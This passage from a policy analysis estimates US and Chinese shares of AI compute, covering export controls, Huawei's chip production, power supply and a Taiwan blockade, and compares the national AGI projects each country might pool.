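Soon after publication, readers objected that Dean's section on chip production covers TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix but hardly mentions Chinese factories. Some pointed to CloudMatrix, a system that Huawei announced a week after the scenario came out. They argued that its 384 closely linked chips would let China run large reasoning models quickly, which it could not do well before. Others replied that Huawei had got the system's logic dies and memory from foreign suppliers, so the system did not prove that China could make such chips itself.

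The forecasters answered that their estimate of China's compute already included Chinese production, smuggling and legal imports, and still put China well behind in 2027. They said CloudMatrix did not change this because it costs about twice as much as American companies' systems for the same computing power, and American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones.

The omission makes little difference to the world total, because Huawei's expected 880,000 H100e are only about 3% of what the world is likely to add in 2026. They matter much more for China's total. If China imports no H200s, they would be about 60% of the 1.4 million H100e it adds. Dean leaves to judgement whether China's share rises or falls, and a model of Chinese factories like his model of TSMC would have helped answer that.

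The reply also implies a lower Chinese share than the forecast does. If American companies spend four to five times as much as Chinese companies and get twice as much compute for each dollar, they add 8 to 10 times as much compute. Dean's user shares for 2027 give the United States about 76% of the world's compute and China 13%, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. Later evidence supports the reply more than the forecast. Customs data put the ratio at about 7 to 1 for all compute since 2022, and it has probably risen. The objection was right about a gap in the method, but the forecast seems to have given China too much compute rather than too little.

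The reply covers only the years up to 2027. The forecaster who wrote it thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (June 2026) extended Dean's model to 2031 in the *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI. They expect slower growth than the AI Futures Project did, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Their model reaches about 370 GW of AI compute in 2031, while the earlier model reached 435 GW in 2030. They expect growth in power capacity to slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold a year by 2031.

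They check the total against the number of EUV machines. About 700 should exist by 2031, and all of them together could make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of their time goes to AI chips, the limit is 390 to 430 GW, a little above the forecast.

The new forecast by Juijn and colleagues also starts from more power, with the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice the 15 GW that Dean forecast for 2025. Dean was nearly right about the number of chips, so the difference probably comes from how much electricity the chips need or from what each estimate includes.

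The forecast divides power among regions as follows:

| Region | Share in 2026 | Share in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not given | Just under 70% |
| China | About 11% | About 15% |
| Europe | About 5% | Slightly above 5% |
| Rest of the world | Not given | About 11% |

China's 15% is not comparable with Dean's 13%, because Dean counts computing speed. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so a share of power overstates China's compute. Juijn and colleagues say so themselves, and give China's current share as 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. These figures imply that a gigawatt in China provides about 40% as much compute as one elsewhere:

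(5 / 11.5) / (95 / 88.5) ≈ 0.40

If that remained true in 2031, an American lead of 4.6 to 1 in power would be about 11 to 1 in H100e. Better Chinese chips would narrow the gap. The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips, most of which are efficient Nvidia models, so 11 to 1 is probably too high even for today's mix of chips.

AI 2027 divides compute by region but does not estimate how much of China's compute would go to AGI work or how much a government would control, so it has no equivalent of Dean's 90%. In a comparison between two projects, its forecast can update each country's share of world compute, but not the fraction of that share each project would control.

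Juijn and colleagues listed Europe's existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW. They expect these to total about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, with Europe's share of the world total peaking at 8% in 2028. The 5% figure for Europe's current share may be too high. If the world's 30 GW grows 2.2-fold in 2026, it will reach 66 GW, and Europe's 2 GW will be only 3% of that. However, the list may miss some sites. Some announced projects may never be built, which would lower the later figures.

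They also describe a more ambitious policy that would raise Europe's share to 15% by 2031. Because chip factories are already near full capacity, Europe would gain chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. The United States would lose about 9 percentage points and China about 1.5, so the American lead over China in power would fall only slightly, from 4.6:1 to about 4.4:1.

A European project on the scale of China's would need several governments to pool their compute. Under the default forecast, France would have 37% of Europe's capacity in 2031 but only about 2% of the world's.

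## What could change the split between the United States and China

At the end of 2026 the United States will probably have about 74% of the world's AI compute and China 7 to 9%, which would give the United States 8 to 11 times as much. Export controls, Chinese chip production, electricity supplies or a crisis over Taiwan could change that lead, mostly by affecting which country gets new chips or can power them. Chips already installed stay where they are, so a country's share of installed compute changes more slowly than its share of new chips.

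Suppose the world's stock triples in a year. One third of the new total is then old chips and two thirds is new ones. A country that had 10% of the old stock and gets 5% of new sales ends the year with:

(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 6.7%

The country's share of sales is half its old share of the stock, but its share of the stock has fallen by only a third. A second year like this would bring its share of the stock to 5.6%. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports for recent sales, 2.5-fold a year, the country would have 7% after one year. If chip supply stopped, its share would not change.

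### Export controls

American companies design so many more AI chips than Chinese companies do that even modest sales to China would change the split. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) models nine scenarios for 2026 based on the B30A, a chip Nvidia was planning for the Chinese market. According to press reports, the B30A would have half the performance of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, at about half the price. A Chinese company could match an American cluster by buying twice as many chips, for about 20% more overall.

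IFP assumes that American designers produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese designers 167,000. Three quarters of the American-designed chips that don't go to China go to the United States, and its partners get the rest. With no sales and no smuggling, the American advantage in new compute is:

(6,890,000 × 0.75) / 167,000 ≈ 31

Sales raise the Chinese total. If factories can't expand output to meet the extra demand, sales also lower the American total.

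| Scenario | Part of planned American-designed output that China gets | US advantage if output can expand | US advantage if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| Ban with smuggling | 4% | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 |
| Conservative sales | 26% of Nvidia's | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Baseline sales | 45% of Nvidia's | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Aggressive sales | 45% of all designers' | 1.6 to 1 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

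(For aggressive sales with expanding output, IFP gives 31% of planned output, but its ratio of 1.6 requires 45%.)

These ratios cover only the chips added in one year. Even in the most extreme scenario, the United States would keep the larger total stock for a while. At the end of 2025 it held 68% of the world's stock and China held 10%. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the American stock would be about 1.6 times China's after one year of such sales and 1.1 times after two.

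IFP also counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s, while Epoch AI counts Blackwell chips as about 2.5. IFP's higher rate makes the American advantage look larger, especially where China depends on its own chips. At Epoch AI's rate, the 31 to 1 advantage would be closer to 20 to 1.

The B30A never became legal to sell. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences only for chips below limits that Forkast, a trade news site, gives as a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 scores about 15,800, and the B30A would have scored 30,000.

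The United States will probably add about 23 million H100e in 2026, and China 1.4 to 2.4 million, depending on how many H200s arrive. The United States would then add 10 to 17 times as much as China, so 2026 looks most like IFP's scenario of an export ban with smuggling.

Sales of the H200 have a smaller effect than sales of the B30A would. Selling a million H200s, about the most the rule allows, would cut the American lead in total stock at the end of 2026 from 11:1 to about 8.4:1. The rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not reduce supply to American customers. In its March 2026 analysis, IFP finds little public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing inventory would reduce that supply, since sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

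New production is different because the H200 uses the same memory stacks as the faster B200, so making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. American customers would lose 1.7 units of compute for each unit China gained. But if all million H200s were newly made, the American lead would still be about 8 to 1, because the United States would lose only 1.7 million of its 37 million H100e.

#### Would sales keep China dependent?

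Supporters of sales argue that each Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei sale. They say that losing this income and these users would slow Huawei's development and keep Chinese developers writing software for American hardware. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds the cost to American companies. It models a gradual break in which they lose 10% of their Chinese revenue at first and eventually all of it, while companies in China, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea can take over the lost sales. The model covers all types of semiconductors, so it provides little information about AI chips in particular.

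Huawei has grown under US export controls. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei's AI chip sales would rise at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion, as Chinese companies looked for alternatives to Nvidia. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a study that found American restrictions had benefited Chinese companies.

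IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, so losing some of them would not reduce its output. It adds that Beijing can protect Huawei's market whatever Washington allows, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that China's strategy is to take American chips while building its own industry.

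The disagreement is about whether demand or supply limits Huawei. Supply is clearly the limit in 2026, since Huawei shelved its overseas sales because it lacked chips, and Beijing held up H200 imports that Chinese companies wanted. Over a longer period, the case for selling American chips to China is stronger. Epoch AI points out that export controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei can fix the faults they find in its software and later designs. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way. Controls therefore protect the American lead now but may help Huawei compete in the 2030s.

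#### The rules in December 2026

Besides the January rule on finished chips, the United States restricts sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Until recently, the rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The commentator Powell reports in the newsletter *Ever heard of Fluorspar?* that restrictions announced on 15 November 2026 target Chinese AI developers by extending American jurisdiction to who can use the chips and for what. If these restrictions end the renting, China could lose access to about 1 million H100e. Its share of the world's compute, counted by who uses it, would then drop from 14% to 9 or 10% of the end-2025 stock, even though the number of chips in China would not change.

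According to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, American politicians were considering further limits in early December that could cut China off from high-end foreign chips and the tools to make them. Chinese officials say publicly that such curbs speed up self-reliance, but Chinese analysts admit privately that the country's AI firms would suffer greatly without American chips.

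### Chinese production

If the United States stopped all chip sales and smuggling to China, China's share would depend on its own factories. In the most detailed forecast available, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of the estimates, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. Most of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory or foreign HBM. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could produce around 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

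#### Why memory and machines set the limit

A leading AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor, because ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls ended those sales. By the second half of 2025, four American chip designers were using nearly all the world's HBM, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

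China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in volume. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will rise from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei will have to share that output with other Chinese chip designers.

Chinese processors are also weaker. SMIC, which makes them for Huawei, can't buy EUV lithography machines, so it makes fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. IFP cites estimates from 2025 that 5 to 20% of Huawei's processor dies worked, compared with perhaps 60 to 80% of Nvidia's.

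Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing speed by multiplying its lead in usable memory by its lead in computing speed per gigabyte of memory. The comparison counts only Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | Lead in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
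| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

Chinese memory production grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the total compute gap only halves. Even if Huawei had as much high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia in 2028, it would produce only about a ninth as much compute.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar result with more generous assumptions about volume. It supposes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Those chips would still provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

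These forecasts imply that China's national share would fall steeply if it had to rely on its own HBM. Nvidia supplies about 60% of the world's AI compute, so 1% of its output is about 0.6% of the world's new compute. Other Chinese designers might bring China's total to 1%. If China had 8% of the stock at the end of 2026 and got only 1% of new compute after that, its share would be about 3.8% a year later and 2.1% at the end of 2028. These figures are lower limits because they leave out smuggling, legal imports and Chinese chips with slower memory.

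#### What would break the forecast

Large-scale smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would raise Huawei's output the most before 2030. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, it would produce about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling that much implausible.

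Huawei could also put slower memory in more of its chips, as it plans to do with half of its 2026 chips. Chips with slower memory would suit fewer tasks, unless new kinds of AI model need less memory bandwidth, but such models would help Nvidia too. The forecast also depends on the computing speed and memory of Nvidia's 2028 chips, and neither figure is settled. Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's if measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% if measured by computing speed.

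The uncertainty is much larger by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if China's memory industry expanded to an optimistic 2 million wafers a month and devoted 30% of them to HBM. Nvidia's output in 2028 would still be about seven times that. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into each chip without EUV machines. Its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, but manufacturers have not yet worked out how to stack large, hot chips without ruining most of them.

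Some analysts expect China to catch up sooner. The technology consultancy Futurum forecasts in *Escape Velocity* that China will overcome its dependence on foreign suppliers of the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2028. Forkast reports a forecast that Chinese chip production capacity will exceed the country's total demand in the same year. Neither outcome would bring China close to the American total, because a country can meet its own demand for chips and still have a small share of the world's compute, and more memory would not make up for slower processors.

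A change in American policy could raise or lower Chinese chip production. IFP notes that in late 2025 most Chinese buyers could still import some older lithography machines capable of making AI chips, and that Chinese manufacturers had no share of the market for such machines. Banning these sales would limit SMIC's expansion, while looser controls on foreign HBM would let Huawei finish many more chips.

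### Electric power

China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, as IFP notes, and tends to build power stations and grid connections faster. That advantage matters little while chips are scarce, because extra electricity adds no compute without chips to use it. It would matter more if American companies had chips they could not power.

This could happen fairly soon. If the American stock grows from 37 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 95 million a year later, the new chips will need about 32 GW at the 550 watts per H100e that Dean forecast for 2027. That is about 6% of average American electricity output. Data centres can draw on gas turbines, solar power, batteries and the existing grid, but growth this fast would strain supplies. Powell counts expansion of the electricity network among the physical limits on American AI plans.

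Other forecasts expect chip supply to limit growth more than power does. Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027 and the most advanced processor wafers to become a more serious one after that. Juijn and colleagues expect a shortage of EUV machines to slow growth up to 2031. If these forecasts are right, the United States may have local power shortages but will still be able to run most of the chips it can get.

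Even a severe shortage would leave the United States well ahead for some time. If half of the American compute stock at the end of 2026 sat idle and China ran all of its 3.4 million H100 equivalents, the United States would still have 5.4 times as much operational compute as China.

Companies would probably send new chips to countries with spare power rather than leave half their chips idle. If a fifth of the chips meant for the United States in 2027 went to the Gulf states, the American share by location would be 67% at the end of the year instead of 76%, but American companies would still own the chips. China would gain nothing unless export rules let it buy or rent the chips.

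Electricity could help China more directly once it has plenty of its own chips. Huawei's Horinger campus uses about 2,100 watts per H100e, so China would need about 78 GW to match the American stock of 2026 with similar hardware. That is about a sixth of average American electricity output, and 8% or less of Chinese output if China generates at least twice as much as the United States. Cheap, plentiful power can therefore make up for inefficient chips, but only if China can make about 40 times as many chips as Huawei is producing in 2026.

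### A war or blockade over Taiwan

Almost all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* puts the island's share of leading-edge chips at over 90%, and even chips made in the United States go there for packaging. Chmura, an American data company, reports that 94% of American imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan as of January 2026. A war or blockade could stop these shipments within days, and it would take years to replace the lost supply with new factories elsewhere.

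Such a shock would hurt China's economy more than that of the United States. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Daniel Carey, who wrote the report, traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a Taiwan crisis and a decoupling of the two countries. The estimate covers all chips, including those in cars, phones and factory equipment. China's large electronics industry probably accounts for much of the difference.

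In AI chips alone, the United States would lose more than China from a blockade of Taiwan. The United States is adding about 23 million H100e in 2026, nearly all of it through Taiwan. China is adding about 1.4 million, excluding H200s, and only the roughly 480,000 H100e that are smuggled depend on current Taiwanese production. A blockade would remove almost all new American compute and about a third of new Chinese compute, or about 60% if China were also receiving a million H200s a year. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* says that TSMC's factories in Taiwan make nearly all the compute America demands, and did the same for China until recent years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry.

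If a blockade cut off the American supply of new chips at the start of 2027, the existing chips would keep running, and the United States would still lead China by about 11 to 1. If Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate, the ratio would fall to 8.6 to 1 after a year, and China would need almost 40 years to match the American stock.

The freeze would not last indefinitely, because American chips would age and fail without replacements and Chinese production should grow. China could make up the difference in two or three years if it produced 12 to 18 million H100e a year, as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. But its factories use foreign machines and materials, and a war would probably cut off many of those too.

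Export controls may affect the likelihood of a crisis over Taiwan as well as its consequences. Taiwan's chip industry has long been called a "silicon shield", because an attack would destroy something China also needs. Lawfare suggests that the shield may weaken as the United States cuts China off from Taiwan's best chips. Tighter controls could then widen the American lead in peacetime while raising the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which would stop that lead from growing. According to The Straits Times, American intelligence agencies judge that Chinese leaders have no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification.

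China could also disrupt supply without a war. In *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, Ruberry (2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Powell adds to this list several gases that chip factories use continuously for etching, cleaning and depositing metal. China has suspended its October 2025 controls on rare earth exports until 10 January 2027. If it later withheld these materials from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, new chips would become scarcer for the United States and its partners, but their existing chips would keep running.

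## The two national projects compared under different assumptions

A US national project could have many times as much compute as a Chinese one or slightly less, depending mostly on how many American companies join it. The comparison uses these inputs, with Epoch AI's median estimates for the developers:

| Input | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| World compute | 16 million H100e | Chips running at the end of 2025 |
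| US share | 72%, or 11.5 million H100e | Location of all chips sold from 2022 to June 2026 |
| China's share | 10%, or 1.6 million H100e | Location of all chips sold from 2022 to June 2026 |
| Alternative Chinese shares | 5% and 15% | Chips Chinese companies own; known clusters in early 2025 |
| OpenAI | 11%, or 1.74 million H100e | Chips it was using at the end of 2025 |
| Five frontier developers | 38%, or 6.13 million H100e | Chips they were using at the end of 2025 |
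| Part of China's compute in its project | 90% or 50% | Dean's assumption for 2027; the illustrative middle case |

Each ratio below is the US project's compute divided by the Chinese project's.

| China's share | Part pooled | Chinese project (H100e) | OpenAI alone | Five developers | All US compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 400,000 | 4.4 | 15 | 29 |
| 5% | 90% | 720,000 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 16 |
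| 10% | 50% | 800,000 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 1,440,000 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 15% | 50% | 1,200,000 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| 15% | 90% | 2,160,000 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

If China has 10% of the world's compute and pools 90% of it, OpenAI alone has about 1.2 times as much compute as China's project. The five developers together have about 4 times as much, and the US as a whole has 8 times as much. China is ahead in only one of the 18 cases.

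The ratio depends most on the size of the US project. Going from OpenAI alone to all American compute multiplies it by 6.6. Changing China's share from 15% to 5% multiplies it by 3, and changing the pooled part from 90% to 50% multiplies it by 1.8. Better data could settle China's share, but the size of a US project depends on a political decision that nobody has made yet.

The two national shares come from chip sales, while the world total and the developers' figures cover running chips, so the table assumes that both countries bring chips into service equally fast. Dividing OpenAI's running chips by 90% of the 2 million H100e sold to or made in China would mix the two measures and wrongly turn a small American lead into a tie. The 72% US share is an average that runs to mid-2026. With the 68% estimated for the end of 2025, all US compute leads by 7.6 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. OpenAI's total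 is uncertain enough that the ratio of its compute to the Chinese project's could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5.

By the end of 2026 the United States will probably have 37 million H100e and China 3.4 million, not counting any H200s. The next table applies the illustrative fractions for each government to those stocks.

| US project | China pools 20% | China pools 50% | China pools 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
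| 10% of US compute | 5.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 30% of US compute | 16 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 65% of US compute | 35 | 14 | 8.8 |

If China received a million H200s, every ratio would be about 23% lower.

### From compute to time

American officials and developers usually discuss the lead over China in months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead. Nobody seems to know how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer.

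A compute ratio can be turned into months if both projects grow at the same steady rate. Suppose each one's compute multiplies by g every year. The smaller project reaches the larger one's present size after t years, when g^t equals the ratio, so:

lead in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(g)

At 4 to 1 and threefold growth, the lead is 1.386 / 1.099 = 1.26 years, or 15 months.

| Compute ratio | Lead at 2.5-fold growth | Lead at threefold growth | Lead at threefold growth with better methods |
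|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1 | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 4 to 1 | 18 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 8 to 1 | 27 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| 16 to 1 | 36 months | 30 months | 14 months |

In the last column, the follower needs less compute each year to match a given model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that methods shared across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold growth in chips, this makes effective compute grow tenfold a year and cuts the lead by about half. Methods that the leader kept secret would not help the follower.

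Equal growth is a doubtful assumption at present, since the US stock is growing about 2.7-fold in 2026 and China's about 1.7-fold without H200s. At these rates, if the US project were eight times as large as the Chinese one, it would have passed the Chinese project's present size about two years ago, while the Chinese project would need almost four years to reach the US project's present size.

The formula also assumes that compute alone decides what a project can build. If Chinese spies copied the best American model, the American lead in models would disappear immediately, though China would still have fewer chips to run the model and improve on it. Better researchers could also partly make up for having fewer chips. On the other hand, the lead could grow faster than the formula predicts, because an AI system that writes software well can help build its successor. The project that had such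 a system first would also have more chips to run it on.

A compute lead looks smaller when measured by test scores, because additional compute brings diminishing returns. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% would therefore score about 62% with four times the compute and 72% with sixteen times. The lead in months stays the same as long as both projects are on the same curve, but it would shrink if something other than compute, such as a shortage of good training data, held the leader back.

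### How much of China's lag compute explains

On an index that Epoch AI calculates from many tests, the best Chinese models since 2023 have been an average of 7 months behind the best American ones, with a range of 4 to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports IFP's estimate of how much of this gap comes from compute. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. From the past relationship between compute and capability, IFP calculates that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, close to the 14 months in the table's last column.

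IFP attributes the difference between 13 months and the actual lag to distillation, or training one model on the output of a stronger one, and estimates that this shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This agrees with the formula, in which cutting the ratio from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1 halves the lead. However, 80,000 Hours presents 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries. That figure makes sense only for the labs, since customs data give a ratio of only about 7 to 1 between the countries.

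The match between IFP's result and the observed lag is less convincing than it looks. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's article adds two months to their lead. China would then be 15 or 16 months behind without distillation, more than the 13 months that compute is supposed to explain. IFP also had little evidence on distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that a small model can learn a lot from a larger one, but it doesn't measure what a Chinese developer near the frontier gains from copying an American model.

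*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps a model start to reason but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit Chinese labs with using their compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

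Followers can also pick up ideas without copying any output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers change employers, gossip, and rebuild published breakthroughs from limited information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

Mertens and colleagues provide the best statistical evidence that compute matters. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated the effect of training compute from those of release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the differences across all the models. The frontier figure comes from breaking down the scores of the top model in each period, first Meta's Llama 2 and later OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both are American, and the training compute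 of the best models grew almost 5,000-fold in between. The figure therefore explains why the frontier moved, but not why a Chinese model is behind an American one released in the same month.

The data also end before developers moved much of their compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks whose results can be checked. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

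Models can perform about equally well despite large differences in training compute. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and xAI used 119 times as much for Grok 4. The two scored 145.1 and 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, with overlapping error ranges. But Kimi came out four months later, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, since GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both American models speculative. A developer's total compute, including what it spends on experiments, may therefore matter more than the size of one training run.

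The compute explanation fits changes over time less well. The United States has taken a growing share of new chips since 2024, so Chinese models should have fallen further behind. But NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in its tests, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an analysis in which the gap in test scores fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% after DeepSeek's September release. A delay could explain some of this narrowing, since chips installed in 2026 may not produce better models until 2027. The 3% figure also comes from a test on which the leading model scored 83.4, which leaves little room for a large gap. On a harder set of tests in late November, the best American model scored 65 and the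 best Chinese one 47.

That second comparison comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports that China's lag may grow from between three and six months to about nine months. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because new American rules reduced its access to rented chips. A longer lag would be some evidence that compute matters, but it could also have another cause, because American developers tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. Anthropic says its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

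### Would pooling widen the lead?

If compute grows threefold a year, the 3.5-fold gain over OpenAI from merging the five frontier developers is worth a lead of 14 months, similar to Berg and Ho's estimate. The lead falls to about 7 months if the follower also benefits from better methods. The gain would come as soon as the merged project could use the chips together.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar question whether the lead would grow. They accept that combining the compute would speed up American development, other things being equal. But China might centralise in response, perhaps more efficiently, and might try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer competitors could reduce innovation. They conclude that the effect on the race is unclear,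 and tentatively oppose centralisation mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

The same inputs can be used to estimate how much China's response would matter. Suppose the largest US project is OpenAI and the largest Chinese project uses 20% of China's compute. The US project then has 5.4 times as much compute as the Chinese one. If the five American developers merge and China does nothing, the ratio rises to 19 to 1. If China then pools 50% of its compute, the ratio falls to 7.7 to 1, which is still above the starting ratio. Pooling about 70% would cancel the American gain, and pooling 90% would lower the ratio to 4.3 to 1. China has more to gain from pooling because its compute is more scattered to begin with. The evidence about Beijing's control over private companies makes 50% more plausible than 90%.

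Readers of the note disagreed about theft. One argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest, and another put numbers on this. If hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, and only a 33% chance with each of three smaller ones because they must divide their effort, their chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%

The numbers are invented. Davidson and Hadshar reply that the government could secure two to five projects to a high standard. They also think a national project would convince Chinese leaders that AGI was worth stealing, which would lead to more attacks.

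One reader pointed out that a single project could also charge monopoly prices for its models and pay researchers less, and would then reach AGI sooner. Davidson and Hadshar agree that the project would have strong reasons to sell its models, but expect that it could sell weaker ones and keep the best for itself. That would also keep Chinese labs from copying the newest models through distillation. IFP estimates that ending distillation completely would add 6.5 months to the lead, about as much as merging the five developers would.

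The sharpest disagreement was over whether a merged project would work well. One reader thought that centralisation would "massively slow down" progress. When asked about the Manhattan Project, the reader answered that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it, so there were few existing efforts to merge. Nuclear fusion seemed to this reader a better comparison, because many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until funding went to a few very large reactors of one design and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion needed better magnets, materials and electronics, and that this difficulty had probably caused the centralisation rather than resulting from it. The fusion example is too disputed to support either side.

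Another objection was that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, software and research priorities, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could still achieve less than a well-run one. When several companies compete, the best-run one can pull ahead, but a country with a single project is stuck with that project's management. In reply, Davidson and Hadshar's side tentatively agreed that centralisation was more likely to slow development, but said a large enough gain in compute could change that view.

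With 3.5 times the compute, a merged project would still match OpenAI if each chip contributed only 29% as much to progress. But the gain in compute comes once, while poor management slows progress every year. If the project made only nine months' progress each year, it would use up a 14-month gain in about four and a half years and a 7-month gain in a little over two.
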